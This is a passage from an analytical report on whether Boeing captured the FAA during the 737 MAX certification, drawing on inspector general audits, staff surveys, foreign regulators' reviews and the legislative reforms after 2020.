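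The Joint Authorities Technical Review advised the FAA to make sure that the manual put enough emphasis on restoring the trim. This suggests that the crew's instructions could have been clearer, though the crew can still be criticized for cutting off the power before restoring the trim and for later turning it back on. The panel also noted that the first officer had gone straight to the MAX. Boeing had justified several exceptions from newer rules by assuming that MAX pilots would have experience of the older 737.

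Nationality may have influenced this dispute, since Ethiopia owned the airline and the United States had an interest in Boeing. Nationality explains the French position less well, because France is home to Airbus and French investigators had no obvious reason to protect an American competitor.

The disagreement about the crew, though, matters little for judging the FAA. The agency had accepted a safety case that assumed pilots would respond quickly and correctly, and such a case has to allow for pilot error. The NTSB had itself reported that crews did not respond as assumed, and had made clear that it was not analysing the pilots' actions.

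### What nobody asked

None of these bodies had instructions to look for regulatory capture. The joint panel examined one aircraft's flight controls, the NTSB examined assumptions about pilots, and the accident investigators examined why two aircraft had crashed. The Special Committee had the broadest subject, but Chao had told it not to evaluate the aircraft or any of the assumptions behind the safety assessments. It therefore had no basis for finding that the FAA had accepted a weak assumption out of deference to Boeing.

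The officials who wrote the instructions also had a stake in the findings. Bahrami commissioned the joint panel and received its report, and any question about favouritism among FAA safety managers would have concerned his own organisation. Chao ran the FAA's parent department. Officials rarely commission inquiries into their own loyalty, though there is no sign that either of them interfered, and the joint panel was blunt about the agency's failings.

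American export controls and the confidentiality of accident investigations also limited what the Joint Authorities Technical Review could see, and it never obtained the contents of the briefings on MCAS that some FAA staff may have received. House leaders had publicly cited Boeing employees' messages about concealing problems from regulators the week before the Special Committee reported, so the committee could have read them. A representative told reporters that it was not in the committee's charter "to look at or investigate email traffic", according to MarketBeat's *Group finds aircraft approval process safe despite crashes* (2020).

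The committee believed its collaborative method helped people speak freely, and it may have been right, because people in aviation report honest mistakes more readily when nobody will punish them. The method is less suited to finding favouritism. A manager who had overruled an engineer to please Boeing would have no reason to mention it, and the engineer might hesitate to raise it in a meeting meant to be friendly.

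How much the panels' silence on capture tells us depends on how likely they were to mention it if it existed. This can be put as a ratio:

P(silence if the FAA was captured) ÷ P(silence if it was not)

The closer the ratio is to 1, the weaker the silence is as evidence. For the Special Committee it must be very close to 1, since the committee would probably have written much the same report either way. For the joint panel it is somewhat lower. The panel's foreign members had no reason to protect the FAA, and some came from places with their own aircraft industries. If FAA managers had openly favoured Boeing on the flight controls, the findings might have shown some trace of it. The pressure the panel described was on members of Boeing's unit, and the panel did not find that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists, which House investigators later alleged. The lack of such a finding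 counts slightly against the crudest form of capture.

But the panel did record an episode that someone looking for regulatory capture would have pursued. The FAA had raised a concern that the MAX's many small changes might together require more than Level B training, the cheap kind that Boeing wanted. Boeing replied that its earlier amended certificates offered no precedent for this and that FAA guidance did not require anyone to consider cumulative effects. The FAA accepted the answer on 26 January 2016. Boeing was right about the guidance, so the FAA may have felt it had no grounds to insist. The panel recommended changing the guidance but did not report who had accepted Boeing's answer or why.

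The panel came closest to discussing national interest when it commented on sharing safety information. It observed that other countries rely on the manufacturer's home regulator to act in their interest, and that this regulator assesses risk "as influenced by their regulatory and cultural environment". On this point, it recommended only that the FAA share more of this information.

The FAA (2022) devoted a chapter of its summary of the MAX review to the recommendations of the NTSB, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), the Indonesian investigators and the Special Committee. An agency can easily go through such a list item by item without anyone asking whether its managers had been too close to Boeing. Ten years of findings by the FAA's Seattle office, which had been requiring Boeing's unit to correct faults since 2009, might have helped answer that question. The JATR advised the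 agency to search those findings for problems that kept recurring or that Boeing had never fixed.

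## What inspector general audits and staff surveys recorded

Others besides the FAA's Seattle office recorded trouble at Boeing's unit. The Department of Transportation's (DOT) inspector general, who is in the same department as the FAA but independent of it, examined the ODA scheme three times between 2011 and 2015, before the FAA certified the MAX. Boeing surveyed its own unit members in 2016, and the FAA commissioned a survey of its safety staff after the crashes. Any sign of capture in the inspector general's early work would be evidence against the claim that no audit can detect it.

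### The 2011 audit

Congressman Daniel Lipinski asked for the first audit, DOT OIG's *FAA Needs To Strengthen Its Risk Assessment and Oversight Approach* (2011), because he worried that companies were choosing the people who acted for the FAA with little involvement from the agency. Auditors worked from August 2009 to May 2011, visiting five of the FAA's ten aircraft certification offices and three manufacturers (Boeing, Cessna and Bombardier-Learjet) and interviewing FAA engineers, unit members and a union representative.

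FAA engineers told the auditors about a unit member who had decided that an aircraft met the fuel system rules. The engineers thought he had ignored other language in the rules that clearly showed it did not. They insisted that the manufacturer, which the audit does not name, take away his authority. The manufacturer disagreed, and they argued for nearly a year while he continued to approve data on the FAA's behalf. The FAA removed him permanently only after the auditors' visit. In another case, a manufacturer asked the FAA whom to appoint to a key position in its ODA. The engineers said FAA managers approved the candidate who had drawn the most objections from the engineering staff.

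In the fuel system case, the FAA's engineers noticed the problem and objected, as they were supposed to, but the agency was slow to act. The appointment suggests capture more strongly, because managers set aside their own engineers' views about who should represent the FAA. However, the audit gives only the engineers' side.

The auditors also examined the FAA's own audits of manufacturers from 2005 to 2008. They found 45 instances suggesting that nobody at the agency had carefully reviewed a certification plan in advance. One of those plans did not show compliance with rules on the design of flight controls. The FAA had introduced software to direct its engineers to the riskiest projects, but it weighted the rule on critical flight controls the same as the rule requiring a no-smoking decal. The agency withdrew the software in 2009 for revision.

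The FAA accepted five of the six recommendations and partly accepted the other, which was to track unit members by name so that people with a poor record could not be appointed again. It called a full list impractical and offered to track only members whom a company had removed. The auditors objected that a poor performer could leave before being removed. They also thought September 2012 was too late for new guidance on appointing and removing members, and left those recommendations unresolved. All these changes were due well before the FAA approved the MAX. By 2015 most of the FAA's oversight staff had received the enforcement training the audit recommended, but they still had no risk-based tools for supervising ODAs.

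### Anonymous faxes about Boeing

The inspector general's next inquiry began with anonymous complaints faxed by FAA employees. Robison (2019), in *Investigation Found FAA Employees Warned of Boeing Influence Over Safety Approvals*, describes a memo about the inquiry sent to the FAA's audit chief on 22 June 2012. The inspector general's staff interviewed people in the Transport Airplane Directorate, the part of the agency responsible for airliner designs, and concluded that managers there and at headquarters had "not always supported" their employees' efforts "to hold Boeing accountable".

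Employees said managers had overturned a staff recommendation to remove the administrator Boeing had chosen to run its ODA, and had not dealt properly with possible conflicts of interest. They saw this as evidence of "too close a relationship with Boeing officials". Many also said they had faced retaliation for speaking up.

Before the crashes, this was probably the closest the inspector general came to a finding of capture. It concerned one named company, and independent investigators had substantiated the complaint. It also reached the FAA in the same month as Boeing's list of 201 changes for the MAX, so the agency had the warning almost from the start of the project. It still does not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition. The investigators established that managers had failed to support their staff, but it was the employees who attributed this to closeness to Boeing. A manager might instead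 have thought the staff were wrong about the administrator.

The investigators asked about favouritism because somebody had sent the faxes, so this was not a routine audit. The memo became public only later, through a records request, so until then the public could not ask what the FAA had done about it.

### The 2015 audit

Peter DeFazio, who later led the House inquiry, requested the next audit to find out whether the FAA had the staff and tools to oversee ODA companies. DOT OIG's *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015) covered six companies, including Boeing, and the six FAA offices that supervised them. The auditors picked five of the companies at random from 46 and added a sixth to include engine manufacturing.

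The FAA used a computer model to estimate how many staff it needed, but the model left out the office dedicated to Boeing, which was the largest ODA oversight office. An FAA manager explained that Boeing was large and unusual, and that the agency had wanted to improve the rest of the model first. More than three years into the MAX's certification, the auditors concluded that the FAA did not know whether this office had enough staff.

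The FAA's supervision was also rather mechanical. Its teams relied mainly on an 18-item annual checklist and an audit every two years. About half of the 123 findings from the audits at five companies were minor, such as a company's use of its marketing name instead of its official name on a technical document. The FAA and another company took more than a year to resolve a finding about informal notes left in a project folder. Of the 159 inspectors and engineers on the six teams, 70 had not done the minimum number of inspections for the year. One inspector, who was responsible for nearly 400 company employees acting for the FAA, had reviewed the work of nine. The inspector general's statistician thought almost 60 would have been a suitable sample.

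An ICAO auditor checking how the FAA supervised delegated work might have noticed the missed inspections, but probably would not have seen how much effort had gone into marketing names and stray notes.

Four of the companies' self-audits recorded employees' concerns about undue pressure, which the auditors thought could lead people to rush safety-critical work. In its guidance, the FAA told its teams to look for trends in these documents, but some offices did so more than others.

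Most of these faults are weak evidence that Boeing had captured the FAA. They appeared across a varied group of companies, including one that makes aircraft interiors, which fits a shortage of both staff and clear guidance better than it fits capture. DeFazio had asked about resources, so the auditors had no particular reason to examine whether managers favoured one manufacturer.

The auditors also accepted that delegation was essential. They wanted the FAA to move further from checking individual projects towards assessing each company's systems, as a joint government and industry committee had recommended in 2012. The FAA's unions opposed a similar shift in 2017. Under the auditors' proposal, the FAA would use the time it saved to examine new and innovative designs. That might not have helped with MCAS, because Boeing had not presented it as new.

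The FAA fully accepted six of the nine recommendations and proposed to reword the other three. For example, the inspector general had asked for guidance on how many company personnel the FAA should sample, and the agency instead offered guidance on the "level of review". The auditors refused to count these three as resolved.

The FAA promised to finish eight of the nine recommendations by the end of 2016. The remaining one, to develop tools for directing oversight to the greatest risks, had a deadline of 31 March 2017, about three weeks after the FAA certified the MAX. The government's tracking page for it, DOT OIG's *Develop and implement system-based evaluation criteria and risk-based tools* (2015), still listed it as open in May 2024.

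### The audit after the crashes

In February 2021, the inspector general published the audit of the MAX's certification that Elaine Chao and several members of Congress had requested, too late for its recommendations to affect the original approval. The auditors found that the FAA still had no risk-based approach to overseeing ODAs, and that engineers in its Boeing office still struggled to combine certification work with oversight. They also concluded that the structure of Boeing's ODA did not ensure that its personnel were adequately independent, a more direct criticism than the 2015 audit had made. They doubted that the FAA's oversight could identify the next serious problem at Boeing.

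The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations. Two were still open in June 2026. One is to revise the changed product rule, and the other is to write better procedures for the Aircraft Evaluation Group, whose members Boeing's pilots had misled about MCAS.

The inspector general's auditors have more access to the FAA than ICAO's auditors do, but they still depend on the agency for some of that access. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that senior FAA leaders "may have obstructed" the inspector general's review of the crashes. The published audit still contained serious criticisms.

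### What Boeing's unit members said

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed employees who acted for the FAA, across several of its airliner programmes. DeFazio and Larsen told their House colleagues that 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. A Wall Street Journal article, reposted on a pilots' forum as *From WSJ*, reports more than 500 replies by late November and quotes the wording that 29% agreed with: "concerned about consequences if I report potential undue pressure".

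If Boeing invited all of its 1,500 or so unit members, about a third replied. Roughly 200 respondents perceived pressure. "Potential undue pressure" is a broad phrase, and some of them may have meant little more than a manager asking when a document would be ready. More than 80% of respondents were confident that procedures existed for dealing with excessive pressure, but someone can know about a procedure and still be afraid to use it.

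The survey did not focus on the MAX, but by then Boeing's unit held most of the aircraft's certification plans. Boeing's presentation of the results acknowledged that "conflict can occur" when employees have to both develop and approve a technical proposal. Bloomberg reported that the House committee received the results from an individual, not in the documents Boeing had formally provided. Claims Journal (2020) reported that the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation in June 2019 and March 2020 about possible undue pressure. Both letters came well over two years after Boeing had asked its employees about such pressure.

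### What the FAA's own staff said

The FAA's safety organisation, known as AVS, hired MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, to assess its safety culture. The full results are in the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Records*. MITRE invited all 7,147 AVS employees and managers to answer an online survey between 20 November and 9 December 2019, and 1,814 did, a response rate of 25%. Three statements concerned outside influence:

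| Statement | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Industry has an appropriate level of influence on AVS decisions about safety" | 39% | 24% | 37% |
| "AVS makes data-driven decisions about safety regardless of external pressures" (such as industry or Congress) | 30% | 22% | 49% |
| "FAA appropriately delegates certification activities to organizations and individual designees external to FAA" | 33% | 24% | 43% |

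Staff in the Aircraft Certification Service, which approves designs, gave the most critical answers in the organisation. Across the three statements, 56% of their answers were unfavourable and 27% favourable. Among senior managers in all of AVS, 56% of answers were favourable and 25% unfavourable, though only 26 managers replied.

The low response rate leaves a lot of room for error. MITRE gave a margin of about two percentage points, but this covers only random variation and assumes that the people who replied were typical of those who did not. If everyone who replied answered the question on delegation, 43% is about 780 people. If none of the other 5,333 employees shared their view, the true figure would be 11% of all 7,147 employees. If all of them did, it would be 86%. The true figure is very unlikely to be near either end. The survey shows that several hundred of the FAA's safety staff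 thought the agency delegated badly, but it cannot show what share of the whole safety staff agreed.

Of the respondents, 77% felt that their front-line manager listened when they raised a safety issue, and 69% were comfortable reporting one. Only 37% agreed that senior managers were held accountable for their safety decisions. Respondents seem to have distinguished between the people they worked with and the people above them, much as the employees interviewed in 2012 had. Unhappy people may have been more likely to reply, but they tend to complain about their bosses in general, and these respondents mostly liked their front-line managers.

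Self-selection can also hide criticism. After the survey, MITRE held 25 focus groups with 93 randomly selected volunteers and heard that some people had stayed away because they were afraid to speak. Participants described companies going over their heads to senior leaders or Congress. One said the message from above was "Don't rock the boat" with Boeing. Another compared meetings with the company to bringing "Nerf weapons" to a knife fight.

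Some managers gave MITRE a different explanation. They thought technical staff had not adapted to the delegation system, followed the regulations too rigidly and did not understand how their superiors reached decisions. This may well be true of some staff. The survey measured perceptions, so it cannot show who was right about any particular design. It also took place while the MAX was grounded and the news was full of criticism of the FAA. Employees might have answered differently in 2016, but there is no comparable earlier survey.

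MITRE nevertheless concluded that senior leaders' response to industry pressure was "at the heart" of the organisation's problems. It delivered its draft in February 2020, and the FAA released it that August. According to FlightGlobal, Ali Bahrami, the head of AVS, told his staff he was "very concerned" that some of them thought management did not take their safety concerns seriously enough. The FAA said the survey would help it set up a confidential reporting programme. Congress also required a survey every year, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation*.

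### Why domestic inquiries saw more than ICAO

The inspector general's staff had some advantages that ICAO would find hard to copy. They received complaints from inside the FAA, and they spent 21 months on the 2011 audit and 15 months on the 2015 audit, far longer than ICAO's visit in 2024. They could also return to check whether the agency had kept its promises. The surveys let people answer without a manager in the room and included direct questions about pressure. In 2024, by contrast, ICAO's auditors interviewed staff whom American officials had prepared.

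There were therefore signs of regulatory capture, or something very like it, before the crashes. The routine audits of 2011 and 2015 mostly recorded weak supervision, which has several possible causes. Favouritism towards Boeing was exposed when employees complained and someone with the authority to investigate took them seriously. International auditors might learn more by inviting confidential complaints from a regulator's staff than by asking another hundred questions about procedures.

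### Knowing about a problem and correcting it

None of this changed the certification of the MAX, because the people who detected the problems had no power to correct them. An inspector general can recommend changes to the FAA but cannot order them. The three audits contained 29 recommendations, of which the FAA accepted 25 in full and rejected none outright. An agency can easily agree to a recommendation when it also proposes the deadline and can miss it. Some of the changes were hard to make, though, and the FAA did train its staff and rewrite some of its guidance.

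A letter from DeFazio and Larsen in the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's records describes a dispute inside the FAA over the MAX's rudder cable, which debris from a failing engine might cut. In 2014 a manager in the FAA's Transport Airplane Directorate wrote that Boeing had not protected the cable adequately. Boeing replied that design changes would be impractical and mentioned the effect on its schedule. The FAA then drafted a paper that would let Boeing show compliance without changing the design, and at least six FAA specialists refused to sign it.

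The dispute went to the agency's internal safety review process. In January 2017 the review panel largely agreed with the specialists. It found that two design changes were practical and that the FAA did not have enough information to decide that the design complied. The FAA certified the aircraft two months later, and in June the directorate upheld the disputed paper. The congressmen acknowledged that there might be reasonable explanations. But this was a decision rather than a perception, and the agency made it after its own experts and review panel had objected.

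When MITRE asked FAA staff what might prevent people from reporting safety problems, 49% of respondents chose the belief that nobody would address the problem, and 34% chose fear of retribution.

Congress had the power to correct the FAA, and its members had requested both audits published before the crashes. Yet on 5 October 2018, just over three weeks before the Lion Air crash, President Trump signed a law that, according to Robison, let manufacturers ask the FAA to lift limits on how their representatives certified low- and medium-risk items.

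## What foreign regulators found when they checked for themselves

A US law does not oblige other countries to trust the result. Boeing's *Changes to the 737 MAX / Validation* explains that the FAA's decisions apply only to airlines under its jurisdiction. ICAO audits the regulator, while a foreign authority validating a design examines the aircraft, so it can find a dangerous feature even if the approving regulator's paperwork is perfect. Its chances of finding one depend on how much of the aircraft it examines.

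### What Europe and Brazil checked before the crashes

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies Airbus's airliners and validates Boeing's. An agreement between the European Union and the United States lets each side accept much of the other's work and focus on selected subjects itself. Canada and Brazil have similar agreements with the United States. These arrangements are sensible because they keep several authorities from repeating the same tests on the same aircraft. But EASA's head, Patrick Ky, said that the EU-US agreement had progressively reduced European involvement in American projects and that this would change, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021).

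EASA validated the 737 MAX in March 2017, the same month the FAA certified it. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) says that its validation team focused on the main novelties that others had pointed out to it, on new compliance problems and on differences between European and American rules. The team looked closely at the new engines, the electronically controlled spoilers and the cockpit displays. It did not focus on MCAS, which was "not adequately highlighted" to it as novel or critical.

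The FAA had neglected MCAS for much the same reason, so the European approval added very little independent evidence about MCAS. But it does weaken one argument that Boeing had captured the FAA, because a regulator could evidently make this mistake without being captured. EASA overlooked MCAS too, and nobody suggests that Boeing had captured the home regulator of its main rival. That doesn't excuse the FAA, which was responsible for the whole aircraft and whose work EASA relied on.

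Poor highlighting only partly explains what EASA missed in 2017. Its first validation examined how crews would manage unreliable airspeed readings and how Boeing had applied the wiring rules, but EASA found faults in both areas only after the crashes. Simulator sessions showed that the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which pilots would eventually need after an angle-of-attack sensor failed, gave them too much to do. The wiring that controlled the stabiliser broke the rules on physical separation, so a fault in one bundle could have moved the stabiliser without any command.

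In October 2017, specialists from Brazil's civil aviation agency, ANAC, went to Miami to evaluate the extra training proposed for pilots of the older 737-800 who would fly the MAX, according to ANAC's *Operational Evaluation Report* (2021). In a statement after the Ethiopian crash, ANAC said its evaluation, published in January 2018, had identified differences between the models and requested training on MCAS. The airline had to show evidence of this training before it could start flying the MAX in Brazil.

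Nine months before the Lion Air crash, Brazil's regulator, ANAC, asked for pilots to be trained on MCAS after a fairly modest evaluation. The FAA had by then agreed to leave the system out of the pilots' manual. ANAC had an obvious reason to mention its request in 2019, and the request does not mean that it knew about the single sensor or the repeated activations, for which training would have been a weak remedy. But it does show that a regulator could recognise that pilots should know about MCAS without reading Boeing's internal messages.

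### The groundings of March 2019

EASA was little more suspicious than the FAA after the first crash. It endorsed the FAA's emergency directive the day the FAA issued it and also let the aircraft keep flying.

After the Ethiopian crash on 10 March 2019, China's regulator was the first to act. On 11 March it ordered Chinese airlines to stop flying the MAX, noting that the Ethiopian and Lion Air aircraft had both been newly delivered and had crashed soon after take-off. The same day, the FAA told other regulators that it was reviewing planned changes to MCAS and pilot training. On 12 March EASA suspended all MAX flights in Europe, including those by foreign airlines, citing technical evidence that the two accidents had similar causes. Canada and the United States followed on 13 March. The FAA said that evidence from the wreckage and refined satellite tracking showed similarities between the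 two flights.

All of these reasons concerned how similar the two crashes were, so the authorities differed mainly in how much evidence of similarity they wanted before acting, and the FAA wanted the most. The FAA could well have waited because it was captured by the industry, or because it was used to deciding on data or was reluctant to doubt its own certification of the plane. A two-day delay is too short to tell which explanation is right.

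China's speed in grounding the MAX is also hard to interpret. The country was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing an airliner to compete with the 737. But Chinese airlines also had one of the world's largest MAX fleets, so the grounding was expensive for them.

### What EASA found on a second look

Wings Magazine reported that EASA set four conditions for the aircraft's return, including its own extended review of the design. About 20 EASA experts worked on the review for some 20 months. The FAA's Seattle office had only slightly more engineers for all of Boeing. The EASA experts flew the aircraft, tested failures in simulators, and audited both Boeing and Collins Aerospace, which supplied the flight control computer.

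When EASA's pilots tested combinations of failures in a simulator, some of the results differed from those in Boeing's documents. EASA also reviewed the hazard assessments for six systems. It found no unsafe condition, but the assessments were poor enough that it questioned whether Boeing had followed accepted practice. Boeing had set the minimum height for using the autopilot by assuming that pilots would recognise a fault in half a second. EASA did not think Boeing had justified this assumption and insisted on one second. It concluded that the weaknesses in Boeing's methods on MCAS "were not an isolated case".

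The wiring fault is the most awkward of these findings for the FAA. The FAA could say the requirements were to blame for MCAS's single-sensor design, but not for the wiring, because an existing rule should have eliminated that risk. ICAO's auditors do not inspect wiring, but an auditor who knew about the fault would have had a stronger case for raising a significant safety concern.

These findings do not explain why the FAA had missed the faults. EASA's engineers could find that a wire was in the wrong place, but they had no authority to ask whether an FAA manager had overruled someone who objected to it. They were also not fully independent, because they needed information from Boeing and time in its engineering simulator. For one failure case, the pandemic restricted their access, and they relied partly on tests by other authorities.

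### Different conditions for the same aircraft

The FAA's directive allowing the MAX to fly again is dated 20 November 2020. Brazil followed five days later. ANAC (2020) agreed with the FAA's evaluation after what it described as "a long independent work". *Evaluation of Boeing 737 Max aircraft continues in Brazil* reports that about twenty ANAC engineers and pilots took part. Canada cleared the aircraft in January 2021, and EASA did so on 27 January.

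EASA formally declined to adopt the American directive and wrote its own, *Airworthiness Directive 2021-0039* (2021), which marks paragraph by paragraph where the two differ.

| Measure | FAA directive | EASA directive |
|---|---|---|
| New flight control software | Required | Required |
| Separation of the stabiliser wiring | Required | Required |
| Sensor test and a flight without passengers | Required | Required |
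| Coloured caps on the stick shaker's circuit breakers | Not required | Required |
| Certain high-precision approaches (RNP AR) | No ban | Banned until further compliance work |
| Pilot training | In a separate FAA document | Required by the directive |

The caps help a crew find the breaker that silences the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column noisily to warn of a stall. EASA banned the high-precision approaches because Boeing had not properly tested how a sensor failure would affect them, and EASA's own simulator tests did not fully answer that question. EASA and the FAA differed over training mostly in form. In its conditions for foreign airlines flying the MAX to Europe, EASA (2021) treated the FAA's training as equivalent to its own.

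The authorities agreed on the main repairs, including the software that prevents a single sensor failure from causing another runaway stabiliser. They disagreed more about what should happen later. The FAA gave priority to immediate safety issues, according to Aviation Week's *The Growing Regulatory Divide From The 737 MAX's Return*, while EASA also got Boeing to agree to further work after the aircraft returned to service, including a study of the old-fashioned crew alerts and a better system for detecting false angle-of-attack readings. Canada demanded a switch to turn off the stick shaker.

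Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes software that runs five checks on whether the aircraft's two existing sensors, one on each side of the nose, behave as they should. As the aircraft lifts off, for example, a working sensor's reading briefly swings to a high value, then settles near zero once the aircraft has gained speed. If a sensor behaves differently, the software blocks the reading or replaces it with a default value, and an alert shows the pilots which side is faulty. Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records and concluded that the checks would have caught every sensor failure in them. This is the company's assessment of its own product, but another regulator could repeat it.

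In October 2020, Fortune reported that Ky was satisfied with the aircraft's safety, although an upgrade that EASA had demanded was up to two years away (Philip, 2020). Congress later tied the deadlines for the upgrade to the approval of the largest model, the MAX 10. Under the FAA's *InFO 25008* (2025), new MAX aircraft must have the upgrade one year after that approval, and existing aircraft three years after it. The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, so the deadlines fall in October 2027 and October 2029. Some aircraft could therefore fly without the upgrade for almost nine years after EASA let them return to service. A foreign regulator gives up much of its leverage over a manufacturer when it lifts a grounding before the manufacturer has made the promised changes.

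### The MAX 7 and MAX 10

The FAA certified the smallest model, the MAX 7, on 3 August 2026. The agency said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts (FAA, 2026). This is encouraging because the FAA had relied too heavily on Boeing in these areas the first time, but it is the agency's own account of its work. The FAA also required a redesigned anti-ice system, because the old one could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it.

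The MAX 10 went through nearly 1,000 test flights, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. Shortly before the approval, a software problem emerged that could affect automated navigation after an abandoned landing. The problem briefly put the certification in doubt, according to *FAA vor Zulassung der Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026), a German news report. The FAA decided that it was not a safety concern and certified the plane.

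That decision may be sound, and a foreign authority with its own pilots and simulators is well placed to check it. The first MAX 10 is due to go to the Canadian airline WestJet in 2027 (Werner, 2026, *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery*), so Canada's regulator has an immediate reason to look. In 2021 EASA said it would use its own validation of the MAX 10 to verify Boeing's updated safety assessments and the new sensor checks. A second opinion is more useful now than after two crashes, provided that the foreign authorities do not again leave the hard parts to the FAA.

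### Whether a rival's regulator can be trusted

EASA is not a neutral judge of Boeing, because Airbus is a European national champion and could gain from any delay to the MAX. But EASA did not act much like an agency trying to help Airbus. It cleared the MAX about two months after the FAA, without waiting for the sensor upgrade. Its flight tests also helped Boeing by showing that the aircraft remained stable without MCAS and needed the system only to comply fully with the handling rules. The FAA required the wiring change too, so accepting that finding does not depend on trusting EASA.

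Rivalry may make foreign validation more useful, since a regulator with no stake in Boeing's success has less reason to overlook a fault. But Airbus needs the FAA to accept its aircraft, and European officials who were unreasonably hard on Boeing could expect the Americans to treat Airbus the same way. That threat might also discourage them from being as strict as they should be.

AIN noted that China was the only major authority that had not cleared the MAX by January 2021. China's trade dispute with the United States and real doubts about the design could each have contributed to the delay. A published technical objection is much easier to assess than a delay, because engineers elsewhere can test whether it is correct.

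### Who rates the FAA

Under its International Aviation Safety Assessment programme, the FAA itself decides whether a country's oversight of airlines that fly to the United States, or share flight codes with American carriers, meets ICAO's standards. Countries that pass are in Category 1 and those that fail in Category 2. Broderick, in *FAA Eyes Changes To Foreign Civil Aviation Authority Audit Program*, counted 78 countries in Category 1 and five in Category 2.

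In October 2026, The Rio Times' *US Audit Flags 21 Gaps in Mexico Air Safety* (2026) reported that Mexico had until December to fix 21 gaps in its oversight, or its airlines could lose the right to add flights to the United States. The FAA also scheduled an audit of India for 16 to 20 November, covering aircraft operations, airworthiness and personnel licensing.

India's earlier experience shows how an ICAO finding can have commercial consequences. According to The New Indian Express' *US FAA to audit India's aviation safety oversight standards from November 16-20* (2026), ICAO raised two significant safety concerns about India in December 2012 and accepted in August 2013 that India had resolved them. The FAA still downgraded India in January 2014, and India did not regain Category 1 until 2015. The FAA audited India again in 2021, five years before the latest visit. ICAO left a much longer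 gap between its audits of the United States.

No foreign government appears to publish a comparable rating of the FAA. The European Union can ban all the airlines of a country whose regulator it considers too weak, but American airlines are not on its list. EASA also authorises individual foreign airlines to fly to Europe, and it used that power to set conditions for the MAX, but this checks the airlines rather than their regulator. A foreign copy of the American programme would probably not have caught the problem with the FAA's oversight of Boeing, because the programme applies ICAO's standards to the oversight of airlines and barely covers how a regulator approves a new design.

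Other countries can pressure the FAA mainly by refusing to accept the aircraft it certifies. Boeing and the airlines that have ordered the aircraft, including those countries' own airlines, then bear most of the cost, so the countries have good reason to refuse only when they can demonstrate a serious fault.

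## How the reforms fared after 2020

Congress had a stronger tool than any foreign regulator because it could rewrite the law governing the FAA. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, Congress had long used that power to encourage the agency to delegate. It changed course in December 2020 with the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020). The years since then are a second test of the FAA's oversight of Boeing, and a failure is harder to excuse this time because everyone at the agency must have known about the complaints.

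### What Congress changed

Much of the Act responds directly to MCAS. A manufacturer must now give the FAA the design details and failure modes of any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, and the pilots' manuals must describe these systems. The manufacturer must also disclose any failure it expects to have hazardous or catastrophic results, and report later changes that would materially alter its disclosures. If Boeing today knowingly withheld a finding like its 2012 simulator result on slow pilot reactions, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

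The Act also bars the FAA from delegating a finding of compliance for a design feature whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic until the agency has checked the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. This would have covered the four-second assumption. But the limit does not apply if the FAA, whose judgement was in question, decides that the matter is a "routine task".

Boeing still chooses its own unit members, but since January 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new one. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the agency has 30 days to decide, can withdraw its approval at any time for any reason, and may not hand that power back to the company. It must also assign advisers to the unit members at makers of large airliners and their engines. Boeing's old procedures allowed unit members to talk to FAA staff only for narrow purposes, but now neither the company nor the FAA may forbid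 them to do so. According to the U.S. Code, Congress also removed wording from the 2018 law that had required the FAA to "delegate fully" the functions in a company's manual unless it found a safety reason not to.

The Act makes it unlawful for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA, on pain of a civil penalty. Interference means assigning conflicting duties or engaging in "blatant or egregious statements or behavior" such as harassment and threats. A manager who quietly gives a stubborn engineer dull assignments and small pay rises might well fall outside that definition. The unit member must report interference to an office inside the company, and that office investigates and then informs the FAA.

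Congress also placed some checks on the FAA's own managers. Manufacturers and FAA employees who work on certification can now appeal against decisions. During an appeal, senior officials must disclose any private contact with the company about it, and the head of aviation safety must give written reasons for the outcome. The final appeal is to the FAA's administrator and no court can review it, so an employee who thinks the FAA's leadership favours Boeing must still take the appeal to that leadership. The procedure could still produce a list of disputes that includes those the company lost, which the House investigators did not have.

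Supervisors who join the FAA from a manufacturer must wait a year before overseeing their former employer. The Act also restricts manufacturers from using recent FAA inspectors and engineers as their representatives before the agency. These are sensible precautions against material capture, but they do little about officials who trust Boeing without ever having worked there.

The FAA was slow to carry out parts of the law. Congress gave it 30 days to convene a panel of experts on Boeing's delegated powers, but the panel first met in March 2023, more than two years late. Congress also wanted a final rule by about January 2023 requiring manufacturers to run safety management systems, which are formal arrangements for finding and controlling hazards. The FAA published only a proposal that month and issued the final rule in April 2024. These delays may reflect general slowness more than any wish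 to protect Boeing, since the agency had also left its main rule on system safety unrevised for eighteen years.

### What the expert panel heard

The Act prescribed a panel of 24 people, including five FAA employees, four representatives of companies with their own ODAs and six union representatives. The others were to include NASA staff, airline safety managers and independent experts. Recommendations needed the support of 18 members, so the FAA employees and company representatives could together have blocked any of them. That makes the panel's criticisms more credible, though it may also have kept out harsher ones.

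The panel's report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, came out in February 2024 with 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The panel members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys by the company and two unions. They also held over 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with FAA staff and with people ranging from assembly workers to a member of Boeing's board.

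Boeing had some influence over what the panel saw. All requests went through two contacts at the company, and the panel members signed a confidentiality agreement that kept proprietary information out of the report. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. Some panel members felt employees were treating the exercise as an audit, which may have made the employees more guarded.

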